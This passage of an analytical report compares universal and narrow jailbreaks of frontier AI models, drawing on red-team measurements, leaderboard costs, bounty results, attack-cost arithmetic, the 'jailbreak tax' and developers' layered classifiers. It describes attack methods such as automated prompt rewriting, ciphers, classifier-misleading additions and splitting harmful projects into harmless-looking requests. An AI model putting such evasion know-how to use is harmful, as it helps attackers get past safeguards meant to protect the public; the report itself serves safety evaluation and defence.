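The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested by the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. Accounts of its 2026 tests on two OpenAI models also describe universal jailbreaks. Finding one took AISI's experts ten minutes on some systems and most of a working day on others, while large automated searches by other testers have found no universal jailbreak on the best-defended models.

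### Expert hours

AISI measures difficulty by the time an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal attack. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. On the first system, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one.

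AISI doesn't name the two systems, so the comparison may not show one company improving its own product. AISI links the progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies and to more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Other recent systems had not made the same progress, and some were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

Difficulty also depends on the subject of the request. Davies reported in December 2025 that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI's report describes a similar gap within a single model. Davies also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

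More capable models have not been reliably harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The attacks were not necessarily universal. Davies concludes that the gains have come from investment in engineering rather than from more intelligent models.

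In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

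The available account of AISI's findings on the next model, GPT-5.6, is second-hand. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before launch. AISI developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar ones.

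OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. It reports in the system card that the search used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is about 80 years of computing on a single chip. This figure measures OpenAI's effort, though, and even a large search provides little reassurance if it misses a jailbreak that a human expert can find in an afternoon.

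The six hours for GPT-5.5 are close to the seven that AISI needed for the second system in 2025, but the first figure is for cyberattack and the second for biological misuse, so they don't show whether safeguards on either subject improved in between. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI bases this on its own tests and on internal and external red-teaming, and it checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. The overview gives no figure in hours, so readers can't use it to compare Astra with AISI's earlier results.

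### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures difficulty in dollars. For its July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 strengthen the attack, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Timm and colleagues drew their 1,000 random attacks from these, and one experienced red-teamer put together the 500 expert-guided ones.

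They tested the attacks on 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half of the goals, reviewed by outside experts, are technical requests for information with little legitimate use. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so they first tested each attack on eight goals per domain. If it succeeded on at least four, it was tested on 24 new goals in that domain. If it succeeded on at least half of those, it was tested on all 72, and the 75 per cent cut-off applied to that final result.

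The measure therefore requires breadth, but only within one domain. An answer also had to help with the harmful request, stay relevant to the attacker's goal and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
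| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

The average cost is the amount spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For the two models where none were found, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate a lower limit. They are 95 per cent confident that an attacker using their random search would have to spend at least $14,200 on average to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

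They also calculated the cost for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. This calculation includes the cost of checking that an attack is reliable, and it counts near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. It puts a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $206. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, which seems to be the simple average. The models rank in the same order either way, but the first figure for Grok 4.5 is more than eight times the second.

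The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. This does not mean the attack was universal in all five domains. Timm and colleagues found no attack, random or expert-guided, that was universal on Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the random attacks they found worked in only one domain.

Errors by the automated graders may partly explain the result in biology. Checked against human labels, they missed 33 per cent of successful biological jailbreaks and 11 per cent of cyber ones. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biological goals would score about 67 per cent, below the cut-off. The errors can't be that even, because ten expert-guided attacks reached the cut-off in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but some universal jailbreaks in biology could still have gone uncounted.

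Grading errors are less likely to explain the results for the best-defended models. In random samples of 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the final human labels included no successful jailbreaks.

### Why two models broke and two held

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed a multilayered system with ChatGPT Agent two months later. FAR.AI's test also found no universal jailbreaks in the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The work on layered safeguards is a plausible explanation, but the test does not establish it, because Timm and colleagues attacked each system as a whole, without switching off individual layers to see which ones mattered.

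Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 show that a developer can strengthen its safeguards in one domain without strengthening them in others. The number of expert-guided attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten on the earlier version to none on the later one. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose.

Expert guidance made attacks far more successful, but mostly against weaknesses that random search had already found. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of random search and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use random search to find where a weakly defended model needs work without hiring an expert, but would underestimate how often an expert could break the model.

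FAR.AI used the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if its safeguards stop every known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably getting usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Failing the standard is strong evidence of poor safeguards, since other developers already use defences that stop the attacks. Meeting it is much weaker evidence of good safeguards, because the standard covers only a sample of known techniques and leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

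The OpenAI models illustrate this limit. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AISI's experts reportedly found them on both generations, some within hours. Two likely reasons are that OpenAI had issued fixes in response to AISI's reports, and that AISI's experts could develop new methods while FAR.AI's attacks were chosen in advance. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to be most useful against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but left them out because each one needs an expensive search against the live system.

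The lower limit of $14,200 therefore applies to one way of searching, and a skilled person might spend much less. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000.

### An automated campaign against Anthropic's models

FAR.AI looked for methods that each work on many requests. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, instead counted how many individual requests an automated attacker could get models to answer. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The attacker was an open-weight model without trained refusals. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least four of them agreed.

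| Attack | Confirmed on Opus 4.8 | Confirmed on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through many candidate prompts, guided by the replies | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) |
| One persuasive rewording | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) |
| Six fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) |
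| Total harmful answers | 1,315 | 620 |

These totals are not counts of universal jailbreaks. The first two attacks write new prompts for each request, so the 620 answers from Fable 5 could come from hundreds of narrow jailbreaks. Many of the requests are also about subjects for which developers seldom build extra classifiers. Franco's ten categories range from insults and copyright infringement to malware, and none is specifically about chemical or biological weapons.

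The figures do, however, put an upper limit on how many requests any one disguise could have unlocked. Each of the six disguises was a fixed method that Franco tried on all 7,826 requests. Even if one disguise accounted for all 17 successes on Fable 5, it would have unlocked only 0.2 per cent of the requests. The maximum for Opus 4.8 is 1 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues' definition allows the guided search to count as a single method. On Fable 5, it succeeded on 5 per cent of all the requests and on only four of the cybersecurity requests, or 0.6 per cent. Even in misinformation, the subcategory where Fable 5 did worst, the guided search and persuasive rewording had a combined success rate of 21.7 per cent, which is not close to "the vast majority".

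Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the guided search largely because it declined to answer more often. Across the guided search and persuasive rewording, Opus 4.8 returned text in 91 per cent of attempts and Fable 5 in 56 per cent. When Franco excluded empty replies, the guided search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 9.7 per cent for Fable 5. But the rate over all attempts better measures how well a model resists misuse, because an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply.

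A revised edition of the study adds Fable 5.1, which was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. The two attacks that Franco ran in full against all three models had a success rate of 2.7 per cent for Fable 5, 5.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 8.2 per cent for Fable 5.1. Persuasive rewording alone succeeded on 7.6 per cent of requests to Fable 5.1, up from 0.4 per cent for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 and has not rerun the Fable 5 test with it, so the change of attacker may account for part of the increase.

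The absolute rates are uncertain too. The strictest judge confirmed 20 per cent of the attempts it reviewed, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5 per cent. Requiring all five judges to agree would cut Fable 5's rate on those two attacks from 2.7 to 0.8 per cent. No human has checked the answers at scale. But the study may also have missed some successes, because the judges saw only answers that an earlier automated scorer had flagged. A software fault also stopped the repeated-rewriting attack on Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories. Franco did not model the output filters and monitoring that a company might use in production, and expects them to reduce the success rate further.

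### Fable 5's bounty and the public claims

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic put it through more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing and reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. If each hour had the same independent chance of success, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. AISI's results on other systems might suggest a much higher rate, but the figures are not equivalent because AISI reports how long its experts took to succeed, while the bounty total includes the time of everyone who failed. Bounty participants may also have less experience than AISI's specialists.

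Pliny claimed to have jailbroken the released model in June, and Anthropic replied that his method had not defeated its classifiers. Both statements could be true, because a method can overcome trained refusals on subjects that the classifiers don't cover. No published test appears to have measured how broadly the method works, and both statements remain unverified. The same is true of further claims Pliny made in July.

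In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with 1,500 attacks, none of which was universal. This is some independent evidence, but Timm and colleagues did not set out to reproduce Pliny's method, and their July test cannot establish what worked in June.

The security company 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These are the company's own figures. The suspension of access in June cut its testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum, and the drop from 91 may be smaller than it looks. The count also does not measure how many requests each jailbreak unlocked. All 11 could be narrow, which would be consistent with the result of Anthropic's bounty.

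### What hours and dollars measure

Hours and dollars are most useful for comparing systems that the same testers attacked with the same tools. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their cost estimates, including the cut-off for a universal jailbreak, and the models' ranking never changed, with Grok 4.5 always the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro next. The dollar amounts changed, and they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would first have to build one or find another method.

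The tester's skill can matter as much as the safeguards. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 per cent of random attacks and 46.2 per cent of attacks built with expert guidance were universal. That is a 26-fold difference on an unchanged model, not far short of the fortyfold difference between AISI's two systems. A report that a jailbreak took six hours therefore means little unless it also describes who did the work.

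Testers also have different access from attackers. AISI works with the companies whose systems it tests, and OpenAI gave it the list of malicious cyber requests for GPT-5.5. An attacker would have to decide what to ask and judge whether the answers were correct. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts through the companies' APIs, and its published costs don't account for the risk that a company notices such traffic and closes the account. The cost could be much higher for an attacker who has to avoid detection.

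Reusing a jailbreak can take much less time and money than finding one. The ten-minute attack in AISI's first test was quick because someone else had already published the vulnerability. The seven-hour attack could take the next person minutes if its inventor shared it and the developer had not yet blocked it. A jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find would work out to about $14 per person if 1,000 people used it. Hours and dollars therefore measure what the first person spends to find a jailbreak, and the time and money later users need depend on how widely it spreads and how quickly the developer responds.

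## Why breadth matters to an attacker, and when it does not

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone planning serious harm usually needs help more than once. The untrained attacker whom Sharma and colleagues have in mind might use a narrow jailbreak to get past one stage of a project, then get stuck at the next. In July 2026, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks, arguing that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

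This reasoning fits some attackers and projects better than others because it assumes that the attacker needs help with many steps, that jailbroken answers are good enough to use, and that the attacker cannot get the same help by asking harmless-looking questions.

### The arithmetic of a long project

Suppose an attacker needs a model's help with *k* steps, and a jailbreak method unlocks each step independently with probability *p*. The chance that it unlocks every step is *p* to the power *k*, as with the questions in OpenAI's bounties. The values in this table are illustrative, not measured.

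| Chance of unlocking each step | Chance of unlocking all 5 steps | Chance of unlocking all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 3% | About one in a million |

Over 20 steps, a small difference in breadth has a large effect. Raising the chance per step from 90 to 95 per cent almost triples the chance of getting help with the whole project. An attacker would need about 97 per cent per step to have an even chance. By this formula, a method that only just passes FAR.AI's 75 per cent cut-off for universality would unlock all of a 20-step project about 0.3 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues' phrase "the vast majority" fits the argument better, although an attacker with a 90 per cent chance per step would still probably fail to get help with all 20 steps.

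### One broad method or several narrow ones

An attacker doesn't have to rely on a single method. Someone with enough time could look for a separate narrow jailbreak for each step, so it also matters which approach is cheaper. Suppose a universal method takes *F* hours to find and *c* hours to apply to each step, while each narrow method takes *f* hours to find and use. The total times for *k* steps are:

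> universal method: *F* + *c* × *k*
>
> narrow methods: *f* × *k*

For example, if *F* is 40 hours, *c* is 0.1 hours and *f* is 3 hours, a project with 20 steps takes 42 hours with the universal method and 60 with narrow ones. With five steps, the universal method takes 40.5 hours and the narrow ones take 15. The universal method becomes faster at 14 steps, because *F* ÷ (*f* − *c*) is about 13.8. All three values are assumptions, though 40 hours is not far from the average of 27 that testers reported for each universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older classifiers.

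The comparison changes if someone publishes the universal method. If 100 people each use it for a 20-step project, the 40 hours of searching average 0.4 hours per person, and the average total time falls from 42 hours to 2.4. With 14 or more users, the universal method takes less time on average than a narrow one, even for a single step.

People can publish narrow jailbreaks too. If all 100 people were working on exactly the same project, sharing 20 narrow methods would bring the average down to about 2.6 hours, almost as low as with the universal method. But a narrow method helps only people who need that step, while a universal method helps anyone with a blocked question in the domain, so many more people are likely to share the work of finding it. However, if a developer blocks the universal method, its users lose help with all their remaining steps at once, while someone with 20 narrow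 methods might lose only one.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops a fuller version of this comparison. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets answered as they spend more time evading the safeguards. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, then compares the total with how long attackers would be willing to keep trying.

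The attackers in this model are novices with less than $30,000, and safeguards reduce risk only by making their projects take longer. Let *E*(*r*) be the total time an attacker spends on evasion to get *r* requests answered. An attacker who would reach a given chance of success after *t* hours and *r* requests without safeguards needs *t* + *E*(*r*) hours with them. *E*(*r*) rises with every request if the attacker uses narrow jailbreaks, whereas with a universal jailbreak it is high from the first request but hardly grows after that. With the illustrative values above, an attacker willing to spend 50 hours on evasion could get through all 20 steps with the universal method, but only 16 with narrow ones.

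Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. The developer could use those months to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues describe the model's parameters as highly uncertain, so the three months are only an example. They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

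### Retries and linked steps

The formula *p* to the power *k* applies when the attacker gets only one try at each step. Suppose each try has a 50 per cent chance of success and the attacker gets five tries per step. If the tries are independent, the chance of unlocking a given step rises to about 97 per cent, and the chance of unlocking all 20 steps rises from one in a million to 53 per cent. With ten tries per step, the chance of unlocking all 20 steps is 98 per cent.

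Retrying a jailbreak helps an attacker only if its failures are random. A method that works half the time on every question will succeed on nearly all of them within a few retries, but retries add nothing to a method that always works on half the questions and never on the rest. Both have a 50 per cent success rate when a tester tries each question once, so the tester has to try each question several times to tell them apart.

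Each failed attempt takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice the account. Anthropic treats a need for many retries as a reason to rate a jailbreak as less severe. Retrying also helps less with wrong answers than with refusals, because a refusal is obvious, but a novice may not recognise a wrong answer and so may not know to try again.

The steps may also succeed or fail together. Suppose half of an attacker's candidate methods unlock every step and the other half unlock none. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance on average, but a method picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of unlocking all 20 steps, compared with about one in a million if the steps were independent. A method that defeats a classifier regardless of the question would behave like this, so assuming independence can greatly underestimate the danger.

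The formula can also overestimate the chance of unlocking a whole project. If a method always unlocks 19 of 20 steps and never unlocks the remaining one, its average is 95 per cent. The formula then gives a 36 per cent chance of success, but the true chance is zero. Some questions are much harder to unlock than others, as Sharma and colleagues' first bounty showed. If an attacker most needs answers to the hardest ones, a jailbreak with high average breadth may be less useful than it looks.

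### Where the attacker is stuck

Attackers don't need a model's help with steps that are easy, that they already know how to do, or that they can look up or do with existing tools. The *k* in the formula should count only the steps on which they are stuck. A novice may be stuck on most of the project, but a specialist may be stuck on a single step, and a narrow jailbreak that covers that step would then be as useful as a universal one.

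A step can also matter more than others because it takes longer. Suppose a project has 19 steps that take an hour each without a model and one that takes 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. A jailbreak that unlocks only the 19 short steps has a breadth of 95 per cent but saves at most 19 hours, while one that unlocks only the long step has a breadth of 5 per cent but could save nearly 500. Ranking the two by breadth would put the less useful one first, because breadth gives every question equal weight.

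In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a stage of an attack a "bottleneck" if it presents significant hurdles to the attacker. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose typical patterns of attack. To identify the bottlenecks in each pattern, they used records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the relative resources each stage requires. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a large reduction in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to be demanding. One of their examples is finding a previously unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months.

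This weakens the case for ranking jailbreaks by breadth alone, but breadth is still useful when nobody knows what help attackers need. A universal jailbreak will probably unlock the help a particular attacker needs, while a narrow one that a hobbyist finds by chance probably won't. For example, if the narrow jailbreak unlocks one of 50 blocked behaviours at random, it has a 2 per cent chance of unlocking the one that attacker needs.

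However, a determined attacker who is stuck on one step can search for a jailbreak for that step. With the illustrative values above, this would take three hours, compared with 40 for a universal method. The developer may never hear of the jailbreak, because the attacker has no reason to publish it.

### Biology and cyberattack

The multi-step argument fits biological and chemical weapons best. Sharma and colleagues based it on published accounts of how AI might help a non-expert and did not test it on novices, so the number of steps a real novice would get stuck on is an assumption. Someone with laboratory training would probably get stuck on fewer, so breadth would matter less to them.

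Cyberattacks have several steps too. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard model with seven stages, from researching the target, through gaining access and installing malicious software, to carrying out the attacker's final aim. But an attacker may already have tools for many of these stages. Anthropic lists scanners and public collections of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) among the resources attackers can already use. If an attacker lacks only a working exploit for a new flaw, a jailbreak that gets a model to write one could be enough.

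An attacker can also test exploits on their own computer. If nine out of ten fail, the attacker can keep the one that works, so the jailbreak doesn't have to be reliable. A novice following a long scientific process, however, may not discover a mistake until much later, if at all. Sorting good outputs from bad can still take expertise, and Anthropic considers a jailbreak less severe when it does.

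A working exploit can be reused, and if the flaw is in widely used software, the same code may work against thousands of organisations. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore allows a higher rating when a jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

How quickly an attacker can cause harm also matters. The three months in Clymer and colleagues' simulation depend on the attacker needing a long time to finish, and they doubt that a developer could update its safeguards fast enough to stop much quicker attacks. A narrow jailbreak that leads to harm within days may therefore be more urgent than a universal one that takes months to exploit.

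Breadth is also harder to measure for cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues point out that when there are many routes to harm, it is difficult to write test requests that represent them all. They suggest testing safeguards on tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If attackers can't jailbreak the model for those, they probably can't for the rest, although a developer would need evidence or expert judgement to support this inference.

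Universal cyber jailbreaks can still do harm. An attacker who wants a model to run a whole operation needs a jailbreak that keeps working from one stage to the next, and AISI reportedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that did so through long tasks. The domains differ in that a narrow jailbreak is more likely to be enough for a cyberattack, especially if the attacker already has the other skills and tools.

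### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, as Sharma and colleagues' tests on Claude Opus 4 showed. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Because it is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, they used mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, got past the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that disappears, counting only the questions that the model answered:

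> jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The tax, meaning the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, a method in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, had a tax of 91 per cent on these problems, which would leave the model solving about 8 per cent of them.

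A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two methods got answers to over 99 per cent of the questions, yet jailbreaking reduced the model's accuracy by as much as 26 per cent.

A universal jailbreak is much less dangerous than its breadth suggests if it has a high tax, meaning that it makes the model much less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tax is often low for newer and more capable models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average tax was 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting.

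Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. One likely reason is that the two studies used different jailbreaks. Several of the methods that reduced accuracy most in the Nikolić study used another model to reword the prompt. Rewording can change or lose part of the question, and a more capable target model cannot recover the missing information. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, many of which put the question into a cipher. More capable models were better at decoding the ciphers, so they lost less accuracy.

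Zhu and colleagues then looked for jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's classifiers and kept the model accurate. They tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests on three models and counted how many exchanges the current classifier let through.

| Jailbreak | Requests that the classifier let through | Accuracy lost on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
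| Closest competitor, a prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to none | Varied |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in 2026, stands out for combining high breadth with little loss of capability. The versions that fooled the classifier most thoroughly reduced the model's accuracy no more than the others did. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the attack adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the addition. They advise developers not to assume, when arguing that a model is safe, that a jailbreak will meaningfully reduce its capability.

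The test used only 25 requests, so the 92 per cent success rate represents 23 successes. It measured only whether the classifier blocked an exchange, not whether monitoring or account bans would have stopped the attacker. The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that harmful ones would show a similar loss. They also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best result for each pairing of jailbreak and question set. An attacker without the correct answers wouldn't know which way was best, so a novice might lose more accuracy than reported.

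Even a low tax can matter in a long project. Suppose all 20 answers have to be right, and the jailbreak reduces the chance of a right answer equally and independently at every step. A tax of 7.7 per cent would leave the jailbroken model with only 20 per cent of the unguarded model's chance of getting them all right, and a tax of 33.1 per cent would leave it with 0.03 per cent. Boundary Point Jailbreaking had a tax of 2 per cent on Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting, which would leave 67 per cent. These figures are illustrations, and an attacker who noticed and corrected mistakes would do better.

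The tax also depends on the kind of task. Zhu and colleagues found an average tax of 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that mainly tested knowledge. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals by an average of 40 per cent. A universal jailbreak may therefore give an attacker accurate facts but much less reliable help with a long task.

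### Harmless answers put together

Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. If they can divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless, a model may help with each part without its safeguards failing. The breadth of any jailbreak would then be a poor measure of the risk.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with pairs of models. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult but harmless part of each task, and a weaker one did the easy but harmful part. In one experiment, the aim was to produce software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 42.7 per cent of 300 tasks. Alone, Opus never succeeded, because it refused, and Llama succeeded on at most 3.3 per cent, mostly because it wasn't capable enough.

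When Jones and colleagues split the work but gave both parts to the same model, the success rate stayed low or fell, so the gain came from combining two models with different strengths. The size of the gain varied. Mixtral 8x7B, a more capable weak model, succeeded on 25.3 per cent of the tasks alone and 31.3 per cent with help from Opus. GPT-4 graded all the results, and no security experts checked them at scale.

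In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) studied dangerous knowledge instead of code. They used a small model to question a larger one with filtered inputs and outputs, and measured how much more confident the small model became in the right answers to multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. Their score gives more weight to gains that leave the small model nearly certain, so a rise in confidence from 10 to 90 per cent counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

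One experiment compared harmless-looking questions with an adapted version of the PAIR jailbreak. In biology, the questions scored 0.95 and the jailbreak 0.43 with one small model, and 0.59 and 0.28 with another. Their scores were also higher in chemistry, although the difference was not statistically significant with one of the small models. The questions set off the filters less often than the jailbreak in every comparison.

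However, PAIR is a weak standard of comparison. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, it reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91 per cent. The result shows that harmless-looking questions can extract more information than a poor jailbreak, but not that they would extract more than a universal jailbreak that does little to reduce the model's abilities. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than working out detailed instructions.

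Both studies used models from 2024, and their results apply best to projects whose difficult parts look harmless. If the difficult part is clearly harmful, the strong model should refuse it and the weak one may not be able to do it, so the attacker still needs a jailbreak. Even then, combining harmless answers can make narrow jailbreaks more useful by reducing the number of steps that need one. If 15 of the 20 steps in the earlier illustration can pass as harmless, only five need a jailbreak, and narrow methods take 15 hours in total, compared with 40.5 for a universal one.

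Developers could respond by blocking more of the harmless-looking questions, but many of these come from people with legitimate reasons to ask. Glukhov and colleagues prove mathematically that any defence which guarantees a limit on how much harmful information a user can piece together must also make the model less useful.

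## How developers build safeguards around the distinction

Anthropic does not expect to stop every jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. In its statement of 12 June 2026, it said it aimed to ensure that jailbreaks either unlock little (narrow jailbreaks) or take a great deal of resources to produce, and to monitor closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. A universal jailbreak should then be hard to develop and stop working soon after people start using it.

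Most layers in this defence in depth work better against one kind of jailbreak than the other, and a narrow jailbreak used only once can be the hardest to catch.

### What the classifiers have to separate

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Cybersecurity is especially difficult because so much of it is dual use, and Anthropic wants the classifiers to treat its four categories of cyber request differently.

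| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
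| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow everything |

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its category. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a classifier usually can't verify either. Low-risk and high-risk flaws are also hard to tell apart, because the classifier would have to judge whether other models could find a flaw that Fable 5 may not have found yet.

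A narrow jailbreak can exploit this ambiguity by making one request look like ordinary defensive work. A universal jailbreak must also work for requests with few innocent explanations, such as help with ransomware, so it usually has to disguise both the request and the answer. The input classifier may recognise the disguise, and the output classifier may recognise the answer. Classifiers should therefore be better at stopping universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

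Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the stricter protections that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, and its classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of the resulting 10,000 examples. This suggests that the classifiers recognise techniques that people reuse, but it is weaker evidence that they would recognise new ones.

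The report also estimates that the four people who answered all eight questions in the public demonstration of February 2025 each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after seven answers, the last question took each of them at least three more hours. The earlier comparison of attack times assumed that a universal method takes only 0.1 hours to apply to each step. If it takes three hours, the same as a narrow method, it saves no time. Classifiers can therefore make a universal jailbreak almost as laborious as a series of narrow ones.

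However, Anthropic warns that the classifiers in its products might be less robust than those in the demonstration because they are smaller and are meant to raise fewer false alarms.

### The safety margin

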